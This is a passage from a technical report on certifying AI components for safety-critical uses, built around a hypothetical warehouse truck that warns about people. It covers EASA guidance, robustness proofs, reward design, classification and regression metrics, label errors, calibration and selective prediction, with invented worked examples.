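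Partly for this reason, EASA limits where applicants may use learned components. Aviation authorities assign each item of software or hardware an assurance level, from A for the most critical items down to E. In Issue 02, EASA says it will at first accept no supervised learning at levels A or B. It limits unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, to level D.

### What engineers can prove about a neural network

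Records can show that a supplier worked carefully. Mathematical guarantees would be stronger evidence, and EASA asks for one kind directly, the limit from learning theory on the gap between training error and true error. Its example measures the model's complexity by the VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of examples, suitably chosen, that models of a given kind can label in every possible way. With n training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

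gap < √[ (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ]

Suppose a simple set of thresholds has d = 10 and its supplier has 100,000 images (invented values). With δ = 0.05, the gap is below about 3.2 percentage points. For a network with d = 1,000,000, even ten million images only limit the gap to about 55 percentage points, which is useless. Limiting it to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images.

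EASA accepts that limits of this kind are often too loose for neural networks, and for now it points applicants to the limits that a large test set provides. This weakens the case against black-box testing, because learning theory provides no useful guarantee for candidate B, and its supplier has to rely on testing instead.

Engineers can prove more about a network's behaviour close to one particular input. Let x₀ be an input and f(x) the network's decision on an input x. The network is robust at x₀ within distance r if

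f(x) = f(x₀) for every x in which each value differs from the corresponding value in x₀ by at most r.

No finite test can establish this, because there are far too many such inputs. One method of proof carries whole ranges of values through the network in place of single numbers. Consider a toy network with two brightness values as inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4. It computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
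s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3

and warns if the score s is above zero. For the original input, h₁ = 1.0 and h₂ = 0.2, so s = 0.5 and the network warns. The table shows the ranges when each input can change by up to r.

| Quantity | r = 0.10 | r = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| x₂ | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| h₁ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.5 |
| s | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.0 |

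The engineer finds the lowest possible score by subtracting the largest h₂ and 0.3 from the smallest h₁. For r = 0.10, this gives 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. Since this is above zero, the network warns for every input in the range.

For r = 0.15 the lower end is −0.1 and the proof fails, although the network would still warn. The lower end is too low because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.45, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.75, and x₁ can't have both values. The true minimum of s is 0.2, and the decision does not change until r reaches 0.25. A successful proof of this kind is reliable, but the proof may fail only because the ranges were too wide. Each layer can widen them further, so the problem tends to grow with the network's depth.

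EASA considers formal methods promising for showing robustness, but says current research limits them to local evaluations, such as the one in this example. It also suggests using optimisation programs to search for small input changes that alter the decision. Developers can then add the altered inputs to the training data.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series, on assessing the robustness of neural networks, covers evidence of this kind, and its second part, from 2023, is about formal methods. The series is organised by model family, whereas the European drafts on computer vision are organised by task. Organising by family makes sense for proofs, which are calculated using the network's weights. Other kinds of model can also be tested for robustness, since a laboratory can add the same noise to the truck's images and run A, B and C on them.

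### Rules, rewards and interfaces

An assessor of a knowledge-based system can read its rules and use a program to check them for conflicts and gaps. The rules are consistent if no input leads to contradictory conclusions, and complete if every input leads to some conclusion. Suppose one rule for the truck is to warn about any upright outline between 1 and 2.2 metres tall, and another is to ignore anything that resembles a trolley. A worker pushing a trolley matches both, so the rules are inconsistent. An outline half a metre tall that doesn't resemble a trolley matches neither, so they are also incomplete.

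The supplier could make the rules complete by adding "otherwise, stay silent", but the truck would then give no warning for a worker lying on the floor. The completeness check shows that the rules cover every input they can describe, which is much easier than covering everything that can happen in a warehouse.

Systems also differ in what they conclude from missing information. *Hybrid-MKNF for Aeronautics Applications* (2026) contrasts two conventions. Under the closed-world assumption, usual in logic programming, a program treats a statement as false unless it can establish that the statement is true. Under the open-world assumption, usual in ontologies (formal descriptions of concepts and their relations), missing information does not make a statement false. If the truck's program has no fact about a person in the path, it concludes that nobody is there under the closed-world assumption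 but leaves the question undecided under the open-world assumption. An assessor should find out which convention the supplier used, because "nobody is there" and "unknown" may call for different actions.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives rewards or penalties for the results. Its designers don't list the correct actions, so an assessor needs to examine the reward. For example, with invented values, a speed controller for the truck might earn 1 point per delivery and lose 100 per collision. If each hour of faster driving adds one delivery and a 0.5% chance of a collision, the average gain is 1 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 points an hour, so training favours driving faster. A 50-hour test would probably show no collisions, but anyone who reads the reward can find the fault with this calculation.

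The simulator and the situations it produced during training also need examining. If simulated workers never fall over, the controller has learned nothing about people on the floor. Delseny and colleagues point out that the controller's own actions also determine what it experiences. A controller that learned early to avoid a narrow aisle may have very little experience of driving there. The supplier should therefore record which situations the controller met and how often.

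Hybrids can fail because of how their parts interact, even when each part works correctly. To apply its four-metre limit, candidate C's checking module calculates height from the size of the figure in the image and an estimate of its distance. If a worker 1.8 metres tall is five metres away but the estimate is twelve, the calculated height is 1.8 × 12/5 ≈ 4.3 metres, and the module cancels a correct warning. The network found the person and the module applied its rule correctly, but the designers let the module rely on distances without limiting how wrong they could be. Evidence for a hybrid should therefore include what each part assumes about the other's output and what happens when that assumption fails.

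### Where the European rules stand

EASA is addressing these families in stages. Issue 02 covers supervised learning in most depth, sets some initial objectives for unsupervised learning, and postpones reinforcement learning. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will later extend it to reinforcement learning and to knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems.

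EASA's draft guidance covers more kinds of AI than the proposed rules do. On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, its term for systems that reason from explicit knowledge (EASA, 2026). EASA took comments until 12 August.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, describes a parallel form of assurance for knowledge-based systems. The first half of the W-shaped process now covers scenarios and knowledge as well as data. According to the post, EASA distinguishes these systems from traditional programs, in which engineers write and can trace every rule. A knowledge-based system's reasoning engine draws its own inferences, so EASA thinks the system needs additional oversight even though people can read the knowledge it uses.

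None of this is in force yet. AVweb, an aviation news site, reported in September 2026 that the comment period on the NPA had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

### Does the extra evidence predict failures in use?

The most direct way to test whether process evidence predicts reliability would be to compare in-service failure rates between components with good and poor evidence. This comparison isn't yet possible in aviation. In Issue 02, EASA cites limited operational experience with its guidance as one reason for excluding the most critical uses. Even if well-documented components did fail less often, the documentation might not be the cause, since companies that keep good records may also employ better engineers.

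NIST's face recognition tests found large differences between algorithms without using process evidence, which suggests that such evidence isn't always necessary. But those tests measured errors that occurred often enough to count. They don't show that a black-box test would be sufficient when the acceptable error rate is one in a million.

Process evidence is better at ruling a component out than at showing that it is reliable. If the supplier's records show that test images were used in training, the assessor should reject the test result. Even if every cell of the data grid is full, the assessor still doesn't know the miss rate. The grid could also lack a cell for people on the floor because its designers didn't think of them. A supplier could then follow all seven steps and still deliver a component that misses the worker reaching for the bolt.

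Formal proofs about small changes have a different weakness, because many dangerous errors involve large changes. Suppose engineers have proved that B's decision stays the same when every pixel changes by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an invented figure). The proof covers some sensor noise. But if a worker in a dark jacket moves slightly in front of a white wall, pixels along the edge of the jacket may change from 0.1 to 0.9. The proof then no longer applies, even though a person would see almost the same picture. The proof also doesn't show that B's decision is right. If B misses a worker in the original image, the proof guarantees that it will miss the same worker in every altered image within the 0.02 limit.

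Proofs can be more useful when a model has few inputs. If A's rules use only three numbers, engineers may be able to check every combination within the declared ranges. This would show what A does with the numbers, but not whether they describe the scene correctly. EASA also expects formal methods to help show that a model keeps its properties when it is converted for the target hardware. That claim is much narrower than "the truck will warn about people", but a supplier can establish it.

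### Requirements by task, evidence by family

An assessor does need to look inside the component, or at least at its history, as the opposing view holds, but the requirements needn't differ between model families for that reason. EASA makes the same distinction between requirements and evidence when it says that introducing AI can't lower safety expectations and that its focus is on the additional evidence and controls. In its diagram of the W-shaped process, a dotted line separates traditional assurance above, including the requirements for the whole system, from the processes adapted to learning below.

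A guideline for the truck could follow this division. The chapter on the task would set the miss rate, the false alarm rate and the test scenes for all three candidates. Separate chapters would list the evidence required from each supplier. A's supplier would provide its rules and the source of its thresholds, and B's would provide its data records and stability tests. C's would provide both kinds of evidence and an analysis of the interface.

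The certifying body should not let good evidence of one kind make up for a failure in the other. Suppose A misses 8% of people and B misses 5%, and the limit is 6% (invented figures). A's readable rules don't justify accepting it, because they don't protect the extra people it misses. Guidelines that made certification much easier for readable techniques could push suppliers towards worse components. EASA has already noticed that aviation's high safety standards lead some applicants to choose knowledge-based approaches. These may suit tasks that experts can describe in rules, but recognising people in images is not one of them.

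Measured benefits might still affect how much evidence a certifier requires. According to mefby, EASA proposes to lower the required assurance level by one step if a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This would give suppliers a reason to measure what their components achieve in use as well as document how they were built.

New techniques will sometimes arrive before anyone has written guidance on the evidence needed to certify them. The certifying body can still apply the same requirements, test scenes and thresholds, but it has no agreed way to look for faults that the test scenes don't expose. It can restrict such a technique to less critical functions until better evidence is available, as EASA did with unsupervised learning.

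## Choosing accuracy metrics from the task

A limit on errors is only useful if the certifying body measures the right kind of error. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022) tells assessors to determine the task, then specify the metrics, and only then prepare the data and run the test. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) recommends that developers choose the metric before considering models or even datasets, and not change it after seeing the results.

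Even within one task, the right metric depends on how the system will be used. Ferrer and colleagues point out that in speaker recognition, a false match may be the worse error in forensic work, while a missed match may be worse when searching for a particular speaker.

### Metrics for a yes-no decision

Suppose a laboratory runs candidates A and B on the same 10,000 frames, 500 of which show a person in the truck's path (all counts here are invented). A misses 25 people and raises 95 false alarms, while B misses 10 and raises 285. In the table, H stands for hits, M for misses, F for false alarms and R for correct rejections.

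| Metric | Formula | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (H + R) / (H + M + F + R) | How often is the output right? | 98.8% | 97.05% |
| Recall | H / (H + M) | What share of the people does the component find? | 95% | 98% |
| Specificity | R / (R + F) | In what share of empty frames does it stay silent? | 99% | 97% |
| Precision | H / (H + F) | What share of its warnings are correct? | 83.3% | 63.2% |
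| F1 | 2H / (2H + F + M) | How good are precision and recall together? | 88.8% | 76.9% |

The miss rate is 1 minus recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

Component A does better than B on every metric except recall, but it fails to warn about 25 people, while B misses only 10. These misses have little effect on accuracy because 95% of the frames are empty, so even a component that never warned about anyone would be 95% accurate.

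### Putting a price on a miss

Expected cost makes the difference between the two errors explicit. The assessor assigns a cost to a miss, c_M, and to a false alarm, c_F, and averages over all N frames:

expected cost = (c_M · M + c_F · F) / N

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, A's weighted error total is 25 × 100 + 95 = 2,595 and B's is 10 × 100 + 285 = 1,285, so B is clearly better. Accuracy weights both errors equally, which gives totals of 120 for A and 295 for B. B is better whenever a miss is worse than about 12.7 false alarms.

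*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) recommends dividing the result by the cost of the best "naive" system, one that always gives the same output whatever the input. For the truck, this would be a component that always warns, at a total cost of 9,500. A then scores 0.27 and B 0.14. A score above 1 would mean that the manufacturer could do better by replacing the component with a buzzer that is always on.

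Expected cost also works when there are more possible actions than classes. A truck might warn, slow down or stop, and each action would have its own cost with and without a person in the path. According to Ferrer, researchers in speaker and language recognition routinely use the metric, as does NIST in its evaluations in those fields, but it is rare in most of machine learning.

The more popular metrics also weight some errors more heavily than others, though nobody has to state the weights. Ferrer compares three systems that each make 90 errors on 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. The system with 90 false alarms has an F1 of 0.69, the one with 45 errors of each kind has 0.55, and the one with 90 misses has 0.18. F1 produces this order by rewarding systems for giving more positive answers. The order may suit a user who thinks misses are worse than false alarms, but the user can't tell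 from F1 how much worse it treats them. The F-beta score, a version of F1 with an adjustable weight on recall, has the same problem.

Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, is often used when one class is rare. CEN-CENELEC's draft on computer vision lists it as a permitted metric. A's balanced accuracy is 97% and B's is 97.5%, so B ranks higher. Ferrer shows that the metric implicitly weights each error in inverse proportion to the frequency of the true class. With people in 5% of frames, a miss counts as much as 19 false alarms. If people appeared in 0.5% of frames, it would count as much as 199, although the injury would be no worse.

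Researchers don't always choose metrics with such consequences in mind. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) collects the reasons papers give for their choices. Class imbalance alone is evidently not enough to determine the metric, since one paper cites it as the reason for reporting accuracy and an average of F1 scores, while another cites it as the reason for F1 and a correlation coefficient.

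### When people are rare

In a quiet warehouse, people might appear in only 0.5% of frames. An assessor can estimate the results there without a new test, provided that A and B keep the same recall and specificity. If P is the share of frames with a person, the formula becomes:

expected cost = c_M · P · (1 − recall) + c_F · (1 − P) · (1 − specificity)

The table applies it to the invented results, with a miss again costing 100 false alarms.

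| Frames with a person | A's precision | B's precision | A's cost per 10,000 frames | B's cost per 10,000 frames | Break-even cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 63% | 2,595 | 1,285 | 12.7 |
| 0.5% | 32% | 14% | 349.5 | 398.5 | 132.7 |

A recognises people as well as before, but its precision falls from 83% to about 32%. This is because there are now far fewer people to find and slightly more empty frames that could trigger a false alarm. The driver would get roughly two false alarms for every correct warning. The manufacturer can therefore use precision to predict what drivers will experience at a given site, but can't apply a figure from one site to another.

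The order of the weighted error totals has also reversed again, and A's is now lower. In 10,000 frames at the quiet site, B would prevent 1.5 more misses than A but raise 199 more false alarms. If one miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, preventing 1.5 misses offsets only 150 of those 199.

Expected cost allows a component to make up for missed people by giving fewer false alarms. A certifying body may not want to accept this, because a person in the path is in just as much danger when the warehouse is quiet. It can instead set a separate limit on the miss rate, which doesn't depend on how often people appear, and use expected cost only to compare the candidates that meet that limit.

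If a system outputs decisions, Ferrer and colleagues reject any metric for which the tester picks the threshold on the test data, such as the rate of one type of error at a fixed rate of the other. NIST uses such metrics to compare face recognition algorithms, and they are useful for ranking. But a user gets the threshold that the supplier set in advance, so a certificate should rest on results at that threshold.

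### Metrics for a predicted number

Candidate C's checking module relies on an estimate of the distance to the person. This is a regression task, and since nearly every prediction is slightly wrong, counting errors says little. The assessor measures their size. If eᵢ is the estimate minus the true value in case i, the two usual summaries of n cases are:

mean absolute error = (1/n) · Σ |eᵢ|

root mean squared error = √[ (1/n) · Σ eᵢ² ]

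Squaring errors gives large ones more weight. In an invented example, one estimator is wrong by 0.5 metres in each of ten frames, and another is wrong by 0.1 metres in nine frames and by 3 metres in the tenth. The second has a lower mean absolute error (0.39 metres against 0.5) but a higher mean squared error (0.91 square metres against 0.25).

| | Steady estimator | Erratic estimator |
|---|---|---|
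| Mean absolute error | 0.50 m | 0.39 m |
| Root mean squared error | 0.50 m | 0.95 m |
| Largest error | 0.50 m | 3.00 m |

Ferrer and colleagues let the application determine which average to use. The erratic estimator may be preferable for estimating how much stock is on a shelf. For the truck, a single error of 3 metres could cancel a correct warning, and neither average limits how often that happens. The requirement should bound the worst errors directly, for example by allowing the estimate to exceed the true distance by more than a metre in at most one frame in 10,000 (an invented limit). It should also specify the direction of the error, because an estimate that is too short only makes the warning early. A longer test may reveal a larger error, so the largest error seen in a test is not a bound.

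CEN-CENELEC includes metrics for both concerns. Absolute relative error divides each error by the true value, so a half-metre error counts as 25% at 2 metres but 5% at 10 metres. This suits uses that can tolerate larger errors far away. The Hausdorff distance, which compares two outlines, is the greatest distance from any point on one to the nearest point on the other. It gives a worst case but is sensitive to outliers, so the draft also lists a version based on the 95th percentile. That version is more stable because it ignores the most extreme points, but a safety requirement may need to count them.

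### Why boxes need a matching rule

If the truck's component had to draw boxes around people, the assessor would first need a rule for matching predicted boxes to real ones. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one of them covers

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Suppose the reference box is 60 pixels wide and 180 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 15 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 45 × 180 = 8,100 pixels and together cover 13,500, so the IoU is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, which CEN-CENELEC describes as typical, this is a hit. With a threshold of 0.7, the same box produces both a miss and a false alarm.

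The rule also penalizes position errors more for distant people. For the person above, a horizontal error of 3 pixels gives an IoU of 0.90. For someone who appears only 6 pixels wide, the same error reduces the IoU to 0.33, which counts as a miss even though the component detected the person. A lower threshold for small objects corrects this.

The assessor also needs a rule for two boxes drawn around one person, since the second could count as a false alarm or as a harmless duplicate. Accuracy and specificity are undefined because they require a count of correct rejections, and an image has no definite number of places where the component rightly drew nothing. Precision, recall, F1 and a weighted sum of misses and false alarms per frame still work because they don't use that count.

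### The Metrics Reloaded framework

There are many ways to choose metrics badly, so a consortium of biomedical imaging specialists wrote a procedure for choosing them. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) describes how a user selects a set of metrics for a problem and then applies them. They wrote the procedure for medical scans and microscope images, but the truck example also shows how it works.

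1. **Problem category.** The user decides whether the output is a label for the whole image, a set of located objects, a class for every pixel (semantic segmentation), or a separate outline for each object (instance segmentation). A component that only warns belongs to the first category, and one that draws boxes to the second. A common mistake is to score object detection by counting pixels. If a nearby worker fills 10,800 pixels and a distant one 108 (invented values), a component can label 99% of the person pixels correctly and still miss one of the two people.
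2. **Problem fingerprint.** The user fills in a list of properties that matter for the choice. They concern what the user cares about, the objects in the images, the test data, and the form of the output. For the truck, the fingerprint would record that a miss is worse than a false alarm, that people are rarer at some sites than in the test set, and that many frames come from the same recording.
3. **Choice of metrics.** The fingerprint determines a path through a series of flowcharts. Where some confusions are more serious than others, the path generally leads to expected cost. The consortium advises using several metrics with different weaknesses, and adds measures of how well any confidence scores match reality if the user needs them.
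4. **Application.** The user computes the metrics in a way that respects the structure of the data. Neighbouring frames are not independent, so the laboratory should calculate results for each recording before combining them. Otherwise one long recording could dominate the total.

The fingerprint replaces knowledge about the field or technique. Maier-Hein and colleagues contrast planning radiotherapy, which needs exact outlines, with tracking cells, where the cells' centres may matter more. Developers could use the same network for both tasks but should test it with different metrics.

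The consortium developed its recommendations between 2020 and 2022 through a Delphi process, in which experts answer successive rounds of surveys and revise the proposals in between. It ran five workshops and nine surveys. Its 73 experts required more than 75% agreement on each of the framework's ten components, and no more than 7% disagreed with any component. The consortium also added expected cost to the framework after people from outside the consortium, working in speech recognition, suggested it in response to a social media campaign.

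This shows that specialists from many fields find the framework reasonable, but not that components chosen with its help do less harm. The consortium acknowledges that there is no known "best metric" to check its advice against. Members also still disagree on details. The framework recommends the F-beta score in several places, while Ferrer, a consortium member, advises against it in her own work.

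Where two options are defensible, the framework provides a "decision guide" that describes the trade-off and leaves the choice to the user. The user must also decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss and what result is good enough. The framework doesn't cover regression, so it wouldn't help with candidate C's distance estimates. Maier-Hein and colleagues expect much of their advice to hold for other kinds of images, but say the fingerprint may need more properties in other fields.

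### Errors in the reference labels

All these metrics treat the reference label as correct, which is risky even with widely used datasets. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) checked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a public collection of street scenes that many researchers use to test object detectors, against new, high-quality labels. It found that at least 18% of the original labels were missing or inaccurate.

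*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes a manual check of 97 KITTI images, in which the reviewers added 430 labels and removed 41. Cars accounted for 425 of the additions, so the original annotators had overlooked at most five pedestrians. The reviewers also redrew 42 pedestrian boxes, so in this small sample, badly placed boxes were a bigger problem for pedestrians than missing ones.

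*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) sorts label errors into missing boxes, misaligned boxes and wrong classes, and finds that the IoU threshold strongly affects which errors count as missing and which as misaligned. For example, if an old label overlaps the corrected one with an IoU of 0.45, the error counts as a missing box at a threshold of 0.5 but as a misaligned box at 0.4.

Label errors limit what a test can show. Suppose the annotators had mistaken a hanging coat for a worker in 10 of the truck's 500 "person" frames. A perfect component would report no person in those frames, and the laboratory would record 10 misses, a rate of 2%, the same as B's. A component could score below 2% only by repeating some of the annotators' mistakes, so the test could not verify that a component meets a 1% limit.

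The opposite error is more dangerous. If the annotators overlooked 10 people in frames they labeled empty, the test would count 10 false alarms against a component that found them, for a penalty of 10. A component that also missed them would be credited with 10 correct rejections, although the misses should have added 1,000 to its penalty. If B missed them, its true miss rate would be 20 out of 510, or 3.9%, not the 2% in the test report. This is a realistic worry because people and cameras both have trouble with poor light and half-hidden figures.

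Checking the labels helps only if the checkers are good. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* found that its partly automated method missed up to 66% of label errors, and that corrections by poor annotators may introduce more errors than they remove. If the laboratory reviews only the frames where B disagrees with the label, it will correct the errors that lower B's score and leave those that raise it, so it should also review a random sample of the frames where B and the label agree.

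### When experts disagree

Using several annotators can reduce errors. If each of three people is wrong in 5% of frames and their errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong in only about 0.7%. But they may all overlook the same figure in a dark corner, and the majority vote is then no better than one person's label. For the truck, testers can stage scenes in which they already know the correct label.

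Some tasks have no independent way to check the right answer at the time of testing. Two specialists may draw the edge of a tumour differently even when both are careful. If they agree on, say, 90% of cases, a component that copies one of them perfectly will score 90% against the other. The score can't be used to tell whether a component is better than the specialists. That would take later evidence, such as tissue samples or the patient's recovery.

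Maier-Hein and colleagues include annotator disagreement in the fingerprint and, where it is high, recommend a metric that tolerates small differences between outlines. Their framework does not cover how to build a reference from conflicting annotations. A certifying body can at least ask for the disagreement rate alongside the component's score, so that nobody treats a difference of one percentage point as meaningful when annotators differ by ten.

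### Who should set the costs

The formulas in this section do not depend on the model family, and Maier-Hein and colleagues make it a principle to choose metrics without regard to technique. Developers often train networks to maximise a particular measure of overlap, but Maier-Hein's consortium does not accept this as a reason to test them with the same measure.

Setting the costs is a safety decision, whichever model family the supplier uses. Whether a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms or 1,000 depends on how badly a truck can injure someone and on what needless warnings do to the driver's attention, so the formulas and test data can't determine the costs. Ferrer advises setting them together with experts in the task. Suppliers should not set them alone, and nobody should set them after seeing the results, because at the busy site A's supplier could win the comparison by arguing for a cost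 of 10, and B's by arguing for 100.

The experts may not need to agree on an exact figure. If their estimates for the truck range from 50 to 500, B has the lower cost at the busy site anywhere in that range, because the break-even point is 12.7. At the quiet site the break-even point is 132.7, which falls within the range, so the estimates don't settle the choice. The manufacturer would then need narrower cost estimates or better data on how often people step in front of its trucks.

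## Confidence, abstention and unfamiliar inputs

Accuracy metrics count every answer a component gives. Some components also output a confidence score, a number that should be high when the answer is likely to be right. The larger system can then act on the confident answers and pass the others to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction, or abstention. On the hypothetical truck, a low score could switch on an amber light so that the driver knows to look for themselves.

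### When the less accurate component is safer

Suppose a laboratory tests two versions of candidate B, X and Y, on the same 1,000 recorded approaches (all counts are invented). X makes more errors than Y, but mostly with low confidence. With each version, the truck hands over the 100 approaches on which that version is least confident.

| | Version X | Version Y |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in all 1,000 approaches | 50 (5.0%) | 40 (4.0%) |
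| Errors among the 100 least confident | 30 | 5 |
| Errors in the remaining 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 35 (3.9%) |

Y's confidence score is almost useless for deciding which approaches to hand over. The 100 approaches the truck handed over using the score included five of Y's errors, and 100 chosen at random would have included four on average.

Coverage is the share of cases that the component answers rather than abstains on, here 90%. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases, 2.2% for X and 3.9% for Y. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for all confidence thresholds. The curves for X and Y cross between 90% and 100% coverage, so which version is better depends on how many approaches the driver can take over.

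A handover does not count as a correct answer. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) sent deferred images to a separate pathway for radiologists and did not count them as diagnosed. For the truck, someone likewise has to measure separately how well drivers handle the approaches handed over to them.

X is also better than many real components at giving its errors low confidence, with 60% of them in the least confident tenth. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) tried to predict which correctly classified images a model would get wrong after a mild visual disturbance. The tenth of images rated most likely to fail, based on ordinary confidence, contained 41% of the failures in one set of tests and 21% in another. A more elaborate score raised this to 49% and 26%. In malware detection, *On the Reliability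 and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) found a data set where the 400 most uncertain samples contained, on average, no more than a third of a month's errors, whichever score was used.

Selective risk counts all errors equally, so it has the same weakness as accuracy. If X's 20 remaining errors were all misses and Y's 35 were all false alarms, Y would be much safer than X. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage level while their errors differ in cost. For the truck, the laboratory should therefore draw one curve for misses and another for false alarms, or weight the errors by cost.

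### Calibration and scoring rules

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the component is right. For example, 90% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write the condition for a true label Y, a predicted label ŷ and a confidence s as

Pr(Y = ŷ | s = t) = t for every t from 0 to 1

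A test never contains enough cases at each exact value of t, so assessors group cases with similar confidence into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the number of cases n_b in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Suppose 1,000 answers fall into two confidence bins. The first holds 800 answers with a mean confidence of 0.99, of which 98% are right. The second holds 200 answers with a mean confidence of 0.90, of which 80% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.028. Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out, so a test procedure has to fix the bins in advance.

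A component can be perfectly calibrated but useless. If people appear in 5% of frames, a component that outputs a 5% chance of a person for every frame is exactly right on average, so its ECE is zero. But it gives the same output for an empty aisle as for a worker two metres ahead.

Proper scoring rules expose this. A scoring rule gives each stated probability a penalty once the outcome is known, and it is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. Let p be the stated chance of a person, and let y be 1 if a person is there and 0 if not. The two most common rules are:

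Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = −ln(p) if y = 1, and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0

It is easy to show that the Brier score is proper. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p = q, and p doesn't affect the second.

The table compares the constant component with an informative one on 1,000 invented frames, 50 of which show a person. The informative component outputs 0.8 for 50 frames, 40 of which show a person, and about 0.0105 for the other 950, 10 of which show one. Both components are perfectly calibrated.

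| | ECE | Mean Brier score | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.05 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.199 |
| Informative | 0 | 0.018 | 0.081 |

The Brier score and the log score differ most on confident errors. If a component assigns a probability of 0.001 to a person being present and one is, the Brier score is 0.998, close to its maximum of 1, while the log score is 6.9. If the component assigns a probability of zero, the log score is infinite, so one frame can decide a comparison between components.

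### When calibration matters

Calibration matters when the truck uses the predicted probability to decide whether to warn. Let p be the probability that a warning is needed, c_M the harm from a miss, and c_F the harm from a false alarm. Warning has the lower expected harm whenever p · c_M > (1 − p) · c_F. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the truck should warn whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%. If a component outputs 0.5% when the true probability is 2%, the truck would fail to warn when it should.

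Only the order of the confidence scores determines which cases fall in the least confident tenth and are handed over. Rabanser and Papernot point out that any recalibration that preserves this order accepts the same cases at each coverage, and so has the same selective risk. They tested temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a network's raw class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it improved the ECE of three networks but did little to bring their curves closer to that of an ideal ordering. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks helped most, because it changed the order.

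A supplier's lower ECE, or even lower Brier score, may therefore do nothing to help the truck hand over the right cases. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to the Brier and log scores, which mix the quality of the ordering with calibration. The two scores also can't be used to evaluate confidence scores that are not probabilities.

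### Two ways to average the curve

Researchers often reduce the risk-coverage curve to a single number. If they rank N cases by confidence and e_k is the number of errors among the k most confident, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is approximately

AURC = (1/N) · Σ e_k / k, summed over k from 1 to N

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, so lower is better. Its weakness is that an error near the top of the confidence ranking affects the average far more than one slightly lower down. If the most confident answer is wrong, the selective risk is 100% when only that answer is accepted, at least 50% when the top two are accepted, and at least 33% when the top three are.

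Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the accepted errors by all cases, including the ones handed over. In the first example this is 20/1,000 = 2.0% for X and 35/1,000 = 3.5% for Y. The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is then

AUGRC = (1/N) · Σ e_k / N

An error now counts in proportion to its position. The next table shows two invented components, V and W, on ten cases each.

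| | Ranks of the errors (1 = most confident) | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 and 10 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| W | 4, 5 and 6 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

V makes fewer errors than W and ranks its answers better by confidence. A randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen error 50% of the time for V and 43% of the time for W. V also has the better AUGRC, but W has the better AURC, purely because V's most confident answer was wrong.

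This also happens with real data. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, a method with lower accuracy and a worse ordering scored better on AURC than its rival because the rival made a few confident errors. Those errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may amplify labeling mistakes. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them.

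Once the manufacturer has set the threshold, the driver gets no amber light for any accepted error, whether its confidence ranked first or 800th. The lack of a warning is therefore no reason for a certifying body to count the most confident errors more heavily, and the extra weight AURC gives them doesn't correspond to extra danger.

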